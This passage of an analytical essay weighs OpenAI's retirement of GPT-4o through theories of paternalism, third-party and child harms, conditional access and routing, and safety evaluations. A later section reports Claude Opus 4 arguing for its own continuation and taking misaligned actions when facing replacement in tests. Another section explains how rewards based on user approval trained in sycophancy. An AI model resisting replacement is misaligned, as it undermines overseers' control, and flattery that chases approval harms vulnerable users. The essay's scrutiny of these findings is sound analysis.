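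The Journal's sources said the reason for stopping was that officials preferred to push users towards safer alternatives. That sounds much like deciding that people who want GPT-4o are bad judges of what is good for them.

Another possible motive, and the most respectable one, is that OpenAI does not want to take part in harming its users. Shiffrin makes a similar argument about the rule of contract law that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. Critics call the rule paternalistic because it seems to rescue people from their own bad bargains. Shiffrin answers that a judge can refuse because she should not help one party exploit the other. OpenAI could likewise accept that its users are competent to run their own lives and still refuse to sell them something it believes is injuring some of them. It would be giving up money to do so.

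Cholbi also thinks some kinds of paternalism are worse than others, and he gives an example that fits OpenAI's conduct well. Suppose someone wants to make a friend more frugal. She might insist that he not give her a birthday present, or she might disable the pop-up advertisements on his computer that feed his compulsive spending. Cholbi finds refusing the present less intrusive and less objectionable. Retiring a model resembles refusing the present, because the company decides only what it will do itself. Routing is closer to tampering with the computer, because the user has picked GPT-4o and OpenAI sends the message to a different model. On this view, OpenAI's critics have a better complaint about the routing in autumn 2025 than about the retirement in February 2026, although the retirement took far more away from them.

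In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell argues that whether an act is permissible does not generally depend on the intention behind it, and that people can be paternalistic without intending to be. He thinks paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is wrong, because it expresses the idea that the other person can't judge well for herself. By that standard, an announcement about low usage and improved successors was fairly inoffensive, but the OpenAI employee's public remark hoping that GPT-4o would die soon was offensive.

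Cornell is right that motives are awkward to rely on here, because OpenAI is a large organisation and its officials may have agreed on the retirement for different reasons. But his own account seems to have the strange result that a company that thought its users incapable of judging a risk could make the retirement less paternalistic by hiding that opinion from them, leaving them no chance to answer it. Shiffrin's account avoids this result because it depends on the company's motive, which stays the same even if the company hides it.

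Neither account makes the retirement impermissible. Even Cholbi, who counts the wrong of paternalism as a strong objection, thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh it. OpenAI's freedom to decline to offer GPT-4o is therefore a good answer to people who say it had no right to retire the model. But that freedom doesn't release the company from its assurances about notice, and it gives no reason to think retiring the model was a good idea.

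### Removing an option for the user's own good

Some people would accept that the retirement was paternalistic but deny that this is a strong objection to it. The philosopher Sarah Conly gives the fullest defence of that position in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that psychologists have shown people to be much worse at pursuing their own goals than we usually assume when we respect their autonomy, and that laws should sometimes remove options that keep people from reaching those goals. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions, and control how much debt people can take on.

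Conly starts with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If a bystander tells him what it is and he refuses to believe her, almost everyone would agree that she should grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are essentially like this. Most smokers wish they had never started, and about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite high prices and decades of public education. These smokers had heard the facts without fully appreciating them. Conly says they "sort of know", and she thinks people live most of their lives in that condition.

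Conly attacks the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist may interfere only if a choice is uninformed or involuntary, but Conly argues that being informed is a matter of degree and that nobody has found a neutral place to draw the line. She would instead weigh the benefits of interference against its drawbacks, including its psychological burden. She also rejects nudges, which steer people towards better choices while leaving the bad ones available. She says that nudges manipulate people and that many choose badly anyway.

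Conly is a "weak" paternalist in the Stanford Encyclopedia's sense, because she would interfere only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. She doesn't claim to know better than other people what they should want, but she would sometimes override even an informed choice. Her argument for withdrawing GPT-4o would run roughly as follows. A lonely man wants friends. Every evening he opens a model that tells him he is wonderful, and every month he sees fewer people. He has read that this can happen, but he keeps opening it. Taking the model away would serve his own goal of having friends.

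Withdrawal by the developer also avoids one problem with Conly's proposals, because the state punishes nobody when OpenAI retires its own model. Conly would ban the production of cigarettes instead of using nicotine detectors to find smokers. Gerald Dworkin's review of her book *Against Autonomy* objects that the state would still jail a manufacturer for selling people something they want, on the grounds that the buyers "are not very good decision makers".

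However, Conly wrote about laws, and she wanted an elected government to pass them. She says that bad reasoning is a general human weakness and so can't justify giving one group power over the rest. OpenAI's staff presumably share this weakness, and their employer has money at stake. Her argument would support a law against models like GPT-4o more directly than it supports a company's decision to remove one.

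The standard reply to Conly is that many of her examples assume people put their health first, and not everyone does. Dworkin points to cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and to Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice who ignored warnings that he would die sooner if he kept working. Dworkin concedes that such cases aren't typical, but they show that someone can take a serious risk without being mistaken about how to achieve his ends. Dworkin adds that for many people, deciding how to live is a central part of a good life, while Conly treats it as one value among others.

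Conly's case for interfering with people's choices to serve their own ends is hard to apply to GPT-4o's users. Mimi, who lost her companion Nova, wanted the relationship itself and did not describe it as a means to something else. An outsider who calls that a cognitive error has to explain what a rational choice to keep GPT-4o would look like. If no such choice is possible, the outsider is ranking Mimi's ends for her rather than helping her achieve them.

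The reply succeeds against the claim that removing GPT-4o served every user's ends, but not against the narrower claim that it served the ends of the users the model was harming. People don't usually want to be deluded, and Altman was talking about harm that users "really didn't want", so Conly seems to be right about these users. Suppose that GPT-4o had 100,000 daily users and that one in a thousand came to serious harm. Both the rate and its certainty are invented. Removing the model would protect 100 people and take it away from the other 99,900, some of whom would lose little and others a great deal. A cost-benefit test could come out either way. If OpenAI could identify the 100, the test would clearly favour protecting only them.

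### Harm to people who never used the model

All of this changes when the person harmed is not the user. The most prominent example is a killing in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said that in early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then killed himself. In December her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's business partner, Microsoft. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) noted that, according to the complaint, this was the first case against an AI company to allege harm to a third party.

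The estate's lawyers allege that GPT-4o spent months confirming Soelberg's paranoia, telling him that his mother was watching him, that delivery drivers and friends were agents working against him, and that names on soda cans were threats. They also allege that OpenAI instructed the model not to challenge false premises and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. These details come from Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*.

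Soelberg's YouTube videos support part of this account. They show ChatGPT telling him that he isn't mentally ill and agreeing that people are conspiring against him. But Collins and colleagues found no discussion of killing his mother or himself in the public conversations, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full record. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, described its safety improvements and did not address the merits. The estate itself says Soelberg was already unstable when he first used GPT-4o. The videos make it likely that the chatbot reinforced his delusions, but they don't show that he wouldn't have killed his mother without it.

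Adams never used ChatGPT, and her estate says she did not know how it was responding to her son. If the allegations are true, no warning he read or waiver he signed could have made the risk to her acceptable, because he had no right to accept it for her.

Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause that case because it overlapped with the first. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI might also have known about one of these risks and not the other. The ruling was procedural and did not decide what GPT-4o did. The distinction is also useful outside the courtroom,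 because evidence that a model is bad for lonely people does not show that it makes them dangerous to others.

It is also hard to draw conclusions about legacy access from this case. Soelberg used GPT-4o when it was ChatGPT's default model, but by early 2026 it had far fewer users. Those who remained may have been less dangerous than ChatGPT users in general, or more dangerous if people with delusions were especially reluctant to stop using it. Etienne Brisson, who founded a support group for victims called the Human Line Project, told the Journal that many people were "still in their delusion". Either way, the benefit of retiring GPT-4o depends on how much more dangerous it is than its replacement. If a newer model would give someone in Soelberg's state much the same replies, retiring GPT-4o would not protect them.

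Later cases concern failures that a change of model might not fix. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users or people around them (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty were new suits by survivors of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February. The survivors accuse OpenAI of encouraging her and failing to alert the police. Months before the attack, the company had discussed warning the police about her conversations but decided only to deactivate her account, and she opened another.

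In a different case, a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Blocking one dangerous person is much narrower than removing a model from everyone, and it also protects others from what newer models might tell him. But a block can easily fail, as Tumbler Ridge shows. Harm to others justifies withdrawing a model, even if every user objects, when the model adds a substantial risk that narrower measures like this one don't contain.

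### Minors and the customers of other companies

An adult's decision to keep GPT-4o can also expose a child to it. A teenager can use a parent's subscription or give a false date of birth, and OpenAI can't see who is typing. Making GPT-4o a paid option in August 2025 probably kept many minors away from it, but would not have stopped a teenager whose parents already subscribed.

The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a group that brings cases against AI companies, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old. Whatever the courts decide, an adult subscriber can accept the risks of a less safe model only for themselves, not for minors who use it.

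One could answer that whisky stays on sale even though some teenagers drink their parents' supply, and that parents are responsible for their own accounts. This argument has some force, but a parent can see how much whisky is missing and may never see a conversation. A developer therefore has to judge a model partly by how it would respond to a child, even if it offers the model only to adults. This favours withdrawing the older model if it is markedly worse for children and many of them get past age checks, and improving the checks otherwise.

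The API raises the problem of consent on a larger scale. A company that builds a wellbeing app or an insurer's help desk on the API picks the model, and its customers may never learn which one. The company may have kept an old snapshot of GPT-4o because it has already tested that version, or because switching would cost money. Its customers then carry any extra risk without having been offered a choice of models or a warning. The argument that competent adults may take risks with their own lives doesn't apply to people who don't know they are taking one.

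OpenAI therefore removed GPT-4o first from people who had deliberately chosen it, and kept it longest where the people affected were least likely to know about it. If consent is what matters, that order is backwards. OpenAI has a partial defence, because much API work carries little of the risk at issue. Wu, for example, used GPT-4o mini to sort posts into categories, and people don't form attachments to a program that does that. The risk comes from products built for long personal conversations. For those, OpenAI could require customers to tell users which model they are talking to and how safe OpenAI thinks it is, or refuse to supply the old model.

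### Cost and legal exposure

OpenAI would not be paternalistic, on Shiffrin's account, if its reasons were saving money and avoiding lawsuits, but that doesn't make them moral reasons. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the cost of keeping old models available "scales roughly linearly" with the number of models. Ten old models cost about ten times as much as one, so a company that keeps every model will eventually have trouble paying for them.

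The same arithmetic makes it easier to keep a single popular model. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but left it available to all its paying users, and to API customers who ask for it. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it. Cost alone therefore need not force a developer to withdraw a popular model. But Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, and it considered Opus 3 its most aligned model at the time of its release, so this is not an example of a developer keeping a model it thinks unsafe.

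The cost of keeping a model available is a moral reason to withdraw it when somebody else needs what the money would buy, such as computing capacity or a safety team's time. If the savings would only add to profit, cost is a business reason. Companies may act on business reasons, but these don't count for much against a serious loss to users, and they don't release a company from a promise.

Legal exposure is harder to classify. California courts have combined lawsuits over GPT-4o from several counties under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective products, which gives them a financial reason to prevent those injuries. When the claims are sound, fear of a lawsuit pushes a company to do what it ought to do anyway.

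Legal pressure comes almost entirely from one side. The family of a user who died can sue, but Brandon Estrella, who credits GPT-4o with saving his life, cannot sue on that basis, and a subscriber who misses the model can hope for a refund at most. A company that considered only its legal risk would therefore withdraw models too readily.

It would probably also say too little about why. Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew about the risk, so an announcement calling GPT-4o dangerous might have helped the people suing OpenAI. There is no evidence that this is why the company left safety out of its announcement. But it would have been a purely business reason, and a bad one, because users still talking to the model needed the warning.

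## The case for access on conditions

OpenAI could have kept offering GPT-4o while warning users about its risks. People who hold the middle position favor options like this because the harm a model does depends on who talks to it, for how long and about what, and a developer has some control over each of these.

Suppose again that GPT-4o would seriously harm 100 of its 100,000 daily users. A condition that protected 80 of them and annoyed everyone else would look much better than taking the model away from all 100,000. OpenAI in effect tested conditional access. For six months from August 2025, it offered GPT-4o only to paying users who selected it manually, and from late September it had another model answer some of their messages.

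### Who gets the model

Age checks are the least controversial condition, since even Mill exempted children from his principle. They are meant to keep teenagers away from a model fit only for adults. Adults lose some privacy, because a company has to see a document or guess their age from their behaviour. Particle News' *OpenAI Sets Feb. 13 Retirement for GPT-4o and Other Legacy ChatGPT Models* reports that OpenAI's notice retiring GPT-4o mentioned age prediction for under-18s. A wrong guess locks out an adult or lets in a child, and even a correct guess doesn't stop a teenager from using a parent's account. The parental controls that OpenAI announced in September 2025 don't prevent this either, because they work only when parent and teenager link separate accounts.

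Charging for access keeps out people who would use the model only because it was available, and the fees can cover the cost of running it. Anima Labs, a research lab that opposes retiring models, points out that Amazon's cloud service hosts Claude models separately and lets customers pay upfront for dedicated capacity. It asks why Anthropic doesn't let customers keep old models running that way. But willingness to pay is a poor sign of who can use a model safely. Someone who thinks of GPT-4o as a partner will be more willing to pay $20 a month than someone who slightly prefers its prose, and a student who would use it harmlessly may not have the money.

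A developer can also require people to apply for access. It can then tell each applicant what it thinks is wrong with the model and ask what they want it for, much as restricted-access programmes do with some dangerous drugs. Applicants have to wait, and they have to explain their private lives to a company. Anima Labs counts a cumbersome approval process as partial deprecation, reasonably, since a developer that wanted to be rid of a model could use a long form to deter applicants. Screening also gives people a reason to lie, since they probably won't mention a past breakdown if doing so would lose them access.

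### How much they use it, and until when

Subscribers had to find GPT-4o in a submenu each time they started a chat. This kept the model away from people who had never decided to use it, and a submenu is also a good place for a warning. Users only have to make a few extra clicks, but this also lowers the usage figures that a developer may later cite as a reason to retire the model.

Usage limits target people who talk to a model for hours every day. OpenAI already has limits, but they are so high that they look designed to ration computing capacity rather than prevent dependence. Platformer reported that in August 2025 Altman told paying users to expect 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5's reasoning function, which is more than 400 a day. In September 2026 the company set the daily limit for voice conversations on its cheapest plan at three hours, according to its release notes. OpenAI addresses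 overuse itself with reminders to take a break during long sessions.

A limit of, say, an hour of GPT-4o a day would restrain even a determined user, while charging a fee or putting the model in a submenu would not. But the limit would also stop a novelist halfway through a chapter. It could cut off someone in a crisis, so the developer would need to pass the conversation to another model when the hour ran out.

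A fixed end date limits how long people are exposed to a model's risks and gives them time to switch to another model. OpenAI set no end date when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025. If it had announced then that it would retire the model in mid-February, users would have had the same six months of access, but with six months' notice instead of 15 days, and they would have known that the restoration was temporary.

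Longer notice is common for programmers. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software projects cope with model retirements, reports that Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for the Claude 3 models it retired between October 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it shut down the Assistants API, a programming interface for building AI assistants. Users still lose the model when the end date arrives. Setting an end date also suits a moderate risk better than a severe one, because until then the developer keeps supplying something it believes is hurting people.

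### Routing emotional conversations

Routing was the most ambitious of OpenAI's conditions, because it was meant to remove only the dangerous conversations. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced the plan on 2 September. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and reasoning models, which spend longer on a request before they answer. OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to trick.

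Later that month, users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. In a critical account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the user lex-au says that technical data from ChatGPT showed messages going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed the routing in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that it decided message by message and switched only temporarily. He also said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

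The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this covered much more than acute distress. The difference matters morally because someone in acute distress may be temporarily unable to choose well, so overriding their choice of model can count as soft paternalism. A widow describing her husband's funeral is also discussing an emotional topic, but there is no reason to doubt her judgment, so it is hard paternalism for OpenAI to replace GPT-4o for her own good without asking.

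Users objected that OpenAI was substituting models without their consent. One subscriber, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, wrote that adults deserved to choose a model that fit their own "risk tolerance" but were getting "silent overrides" instead. The Decoder reported that another accused OpenAI of discriminating against mentally ill and neurodivergent users, and of denying service to paying customers who were safe and only wanted to vent.

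OpenAI could largely have avoided the charge of secrecy. In August, Altman said ChatGPT would begin to show which model was handling a query, but by late September Turley said only that users could ask. OpenAI may have worried that a visible label would upset someone in distress by revealing that a filter had caught their message. But it could have explained the routing when a subscriber selected GPT-4o and asked them to accept it as a condition of use. The user would then already have agreed to any later switch.

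That would not have satisfied everyone. In Wu's sample of #keep4o posts, 39% of those demanding an end to routing and similar interventions also argued that nothing else was equivalent to GPT-4o, and 30% praised its style or the quality of its replies. Only 15% appealed to users' rights, compared with 50% of the posts demanding user control. These figures also cover objections to other changes in the model's behaviour, but they suggest that many people objected mainly because they found the substitute worse.

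Routing also affects the conversations that many supporters valued. A programmer who likes GPT-4o's explanations loses nothing, but emotional conversation with her companion Nova was presumably much of what Mimi was paying for.

The router can also miss the people it is meant to protect. A man who asks whether his delivery driver is spying on him may write calmly, and a router that screens for emotion could let his message through to GPT-4o. Even when the router catches a message, the conversation returns to GPT-4o a few messages later.

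In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users, saying they preferred the ordinary chat experience. This also ended distress routing for them, which OpenAI justified, according to The Decoder, by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, the users who could select GPT-4o. If the benchmark explanation was sincere, OpenAI saw distress routing at least partly as a way to compensate for models that handled distress badly.

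### What six months of conditions achieved

The conditions greatly reduced exposure to GPT-4o. It was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, but by January 2026 only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Even if everyone had used it before, and each person who stayed was ten times as likely to come to harm as the average user had been, the total harm from GPT-4o would still have fallen by about 99%. Nearly all of that drop would come from the new default, the fee and the submenu, the crudest conditions on the list.

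This is the best argument for the middle position, but it is about totals, and a lower total doesn't make the model any safer for a person who keeps using it. OpenAI's retirement notice gave a figure for use but none for harm, so outsiders can't tell how the remaining subscribers fared. If the Journal's sources are right that officials found the harm hard to contain, then OpenAI, which has the most data, tried conditions and decided they weren't enough.

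OpenAI tried a loose version of these conditions. Any subscriber could use GPT-4o without applying, and OpenAI set no end date until two weeks before it withdrew the model. Its experience is decent evidence that routing and a fee don't solve the problem, but weak evidence about whether a stricter programme would.

### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 3 comes closest to a standing programme of conditional access. The model was retired in January 2026, but paying users can still use it in the Claude app, and API customers can apply for access. Anthropic says it intends to "grant access liberally" and has announced no end date for access.

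Anthropic chose Opus 3 for its character, praising its honesty, emotional sensitivity and fondness for philosophical monologues. It also wanted to act on preferences the model had expressed in a "retirement interview", a structured conversation about its withdrawal. One result was a newsletter of weekly essays by Opus 3, which Anthropic reviews before publication but does not edit. In its announcement, Anthropic raised no concern that Opus 3 was harming users. The case therefore shows that a developer can keep at least one retired model available on conditions. Because Anthropic didn't set those conditions to make a risky model acceptable, the case can't show that they would do so.

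Anthropic asks programmers to apply for access but lets chat subscribers in without applying. For a model like GPT-4o, which is risky to its own users, a developer would have to make chat users apply instead, because the danger lies mostly in long personal chats.

Old models may need less protection against misuse than one would expect. People get better at defeating a model's safeguards over time, which is a reason to retire old models. Anima Labs replies that someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon is limited mainly by what the model can do, and so gains more from a new one. This reply is sensible for attackers, but it doesn't address the risks an old model may pose to a lonely subscriber.

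The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* criticises how Anthropic has handled Opus 3. It argues that when a company writes about a model's wellbeing and gives it a newsletter, it encourages vulnerable people to believe the chatbot is conscious, and does so for publicity. The article offers no evidence that Opus 3 has harmed anyone, and its complaint is mainly about presentation, so Anthropic could drop the newsletter without changing access to the model. But the complaint is a fair warning for conditional access generally, since a programme meant to manage users' attachment to a model can easily encourage that attachment.

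### Whether retirement creates risks of its own

Another argument for keeping old models is that retiring them may itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists this first among the downsides of retirement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors".

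Anthropic concluded that it should train models to respond better to the prospect of replacement and make real retirements less threatening to them. It has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, without promising to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then published a help page, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, with advice for users losing a model.

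Preserving a model's weights costs little compared with serving the model to the public, and it makes retirement reversible. A developer that withdrew a model in a hurry could bring it back later on stricter conditions. Anima Labs thinks this option is less valuable than it sounds, because a company that can bring a model back may never do so, and relationships and working habits built around the model don't simply resume after a long absence.

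Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, goes much further than Anthropic. Writing for Anima Labs, Starlight claims many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own deprecation, and that retiring them is therefore disrespectful. Newer models are less averse, but Starlight suspects this is because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company, in ways that damage them and make future models harder to align, or train to act as people intend. The lab's archive contains 630 interviews with 14 Claude models, and Anima Labs says all the current ones expressed a preference for continuing. Starlight calls the essay unfinished and says the lab's founders did not review this version.

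The evidence for all this is thin. An interview shows what a model writes when asked about being switched off, and Anthropic concedes that context can bias the answers. Starlight's reading is also difficult to test, because it counts strong aversion as a sign of harm and weak aversion as a sign of damage. The Opus 4 tests are better evidence because they recorded what the model did in a scenario, but the testers had deliberately removed the acceptable options.

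Even if the claim is right, it would be a good reason to preserve weights, and perhaps to keep old models running for researchers, but not much of a reason to keep offering a model to people it may be harming. Anthropic promises to preserve every model but promises continued public access to only one.

### Paternalism by degrees, or a fig leaf

Defenders of adult choice can object that conditions are just a milder form of paternalism. If a competent adult may use GPT-4o, it is unclear why she should need permission or have to stop after an hour.

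This objection is fair against some conditions but not others. A daily limit overrides an informed adult's decision if the developer imposes it for the user's own good, but a warning or an age check doesn't. The limit would be less objectionable if users set it themselves and the developer only enforced it. Requiring users to apply for access is close to requiring a doctor's certificate to buy poison, which Mill opposed. He was willing to have sellers record the buyer's name and purpose, but only to guard against crime, and sellers couldn't judge whether the purpose was good enough. A developer can reply that it has no duty to supply the model and may attach terms when it does. That answers the complaint about rights, but it doesn't make a pointless or humiliating term more reasonable.

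People who want the model withdrawn object that conditions let a company look responsible while it keeps selling something it believes is dangerous. OpenAI collected at least $20 a month from each GPT-4o subscriber while it routed their most sensitive messages to another model. A company can also use a signed acknowledgement mainly to shift blame to the customer.

One test of a real safeguard is whether the developer says in advance what result would make it end access, and then publishes the results. With GPT-4o, Altman said that OpenAI would watch usage. Usage figures can show whether a model is popular enough to keep, but not whether the conditions are protecting anyone.

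The critics have an even stronger point about who gets past the conditions. Someone who depends on GPT-4o will pay, open the submenu every evening and fill in whatever form the company provides. The conditions mostly deter people who didn't care much, so they prevent new attachments better than they protect people who are already attached. A developer could go further and close the model to new users, which would at least stop the problem from growing. The remaining users would be the ones the critics worry about most, and they would still need daily limits, routing they had agreed to, or help with leaving.

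## How much less safe the older model is

Whether OpenAI should have kept, restricted or withdrawn GPT-4o depends a good deal on how much more dangerous it is than the models that replaced it. No publicly available number measures that difference directly. There is a fairly good explanation of why the model flatters people, and there are tests of how it replies to people in trouble. Lawsuits and reported cases are harder to interpret.

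### Why training on preferences produces flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its chat models. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

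Some made-up numbers show how combining training signals can go wrong. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and helpfulness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely.

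A thumbs-up records only what a user thought of one reply. A user who is slowly developing a delusion may like every message that confirms it, and so give high ratings to the replies that are harming him.

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. To Vima reported that when one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised.

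OpenAI missed the update's sycophancy because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' reaction even though user approval had helped cause the problem. It restored the previous version within days, later called the launch "the wrong call", and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

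The April update is weak evidence against the model Keep4o wants back, since the coalition that asked for open weights wanted the March version. But the Journal reported that GPT-4o remained sycophantic after OpenAI went back to the March version. One would expect this if its sycophancy came partly from the millions of user preferences OpenAI had trained it on, and not just from one badly weighted signal.

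### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test messages and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The trials are more convincing than the fixed test, where a good result is unsurprising because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5.

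In October 2025 the company published a comparison of how the models respond to distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, some from GPT-4o and some from an updated GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these results:

| Type of conversation | Sample size | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
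|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

These differences are substantial, but they don't show how either model does in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI also gave the reductions without the underlying rates, so a 39% reduction could mean that bad replies fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. The clinicians didn't always agree on what a good reply was, and their ratings matched 71% to 77% of the time.

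The safety gap also depends on which version of GPT-5 is compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5, as launched in August 2025, gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. But that version did badly on the harder tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, scoring 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, while the October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. The safety case for moving people off GPT-4o was therefore much stronger in February 2026 than in August 2025, when OpenAI first tried to move them.

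GPT-5 was not safer in every respect. At launch, its main chat model handled requests for illicit advice better than GPT-4o did, but it was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content to be low in severity. The two models were about equally good at resisting attempts to trick them into breaking the rules. GPT-4o's clearest disadvantage is in conversations with people who are distressed, deluded or very attached to it, which are the conversations that worry its critics most.

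OpenAI had an interest in making its new model look good. But it was also facing lawsuits over GPT-4o, which gave it a reason not to publish evidence that GPT-4o handled suicidal users worse. So GPT-5 was probably better at handling them, though the exact percentages deserve less trust.

### Keeman and Keeman's test

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. It used 14 scenarios designed by a clinical psychologist, eight about mental health and six about companionship. Each was a script of ten messages in which a user typically describes a problem, presses for advice, becomes more attached or distressed, and finally reaches some resolution.

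The researchers sent the same messages through the API to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, with a short instruction to be warm, helpful and honest about their limitations. They ran each scenario five times per model, for a total of 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account. The composite score was a weighted average of the six.

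| Quality (weight in the composite) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (15%) | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability (15%) | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency (10%) | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection (30%) | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety (20%) | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Boundary safety (10%) | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
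| Composite | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models were alike. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the models did not differ significantly in empathy. GPT-5-mini was better at crisis detection, which means noticing signs of danger and responding to them. GPT-4o was better at advice safety, which means avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional questions to professionals.

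The gaps are much larger in some scenarios than on average. With a 17-year-old in acute distress who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection averaged 3.6 on the second and third messages, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In another scenario, a lonely retiree grows dependent on the chatbot. By the eighth message, GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4.0, while GPT-5-mini's was still close to 10. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5-mini with a user who had panic attacks, scoring 9.68 to 7.64 for advice safety.

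The composite score does not settle which model is safer overall, because it depends on how much each kind of mistake counts. Keeman and Keeman gave crisis detection a weight of 30% and advice safety 20%, because they consider missing a crisis the worse error. That seems reasonable, but swapping the two weights gives GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini the same score, 9.20.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what they had lost. They suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable, and that people remembered its occasional brilliant replies and forgot the mediocre ones. This is possible, but no users took part in the study, and GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. The empathy result is also weaker than it looks, because all three models averaged almost 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear. A judge that scores replies for emotional attunement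 might miss humour, phrasing or whatever made Nova seem like himself to Mimi.

The study has several other limitations:

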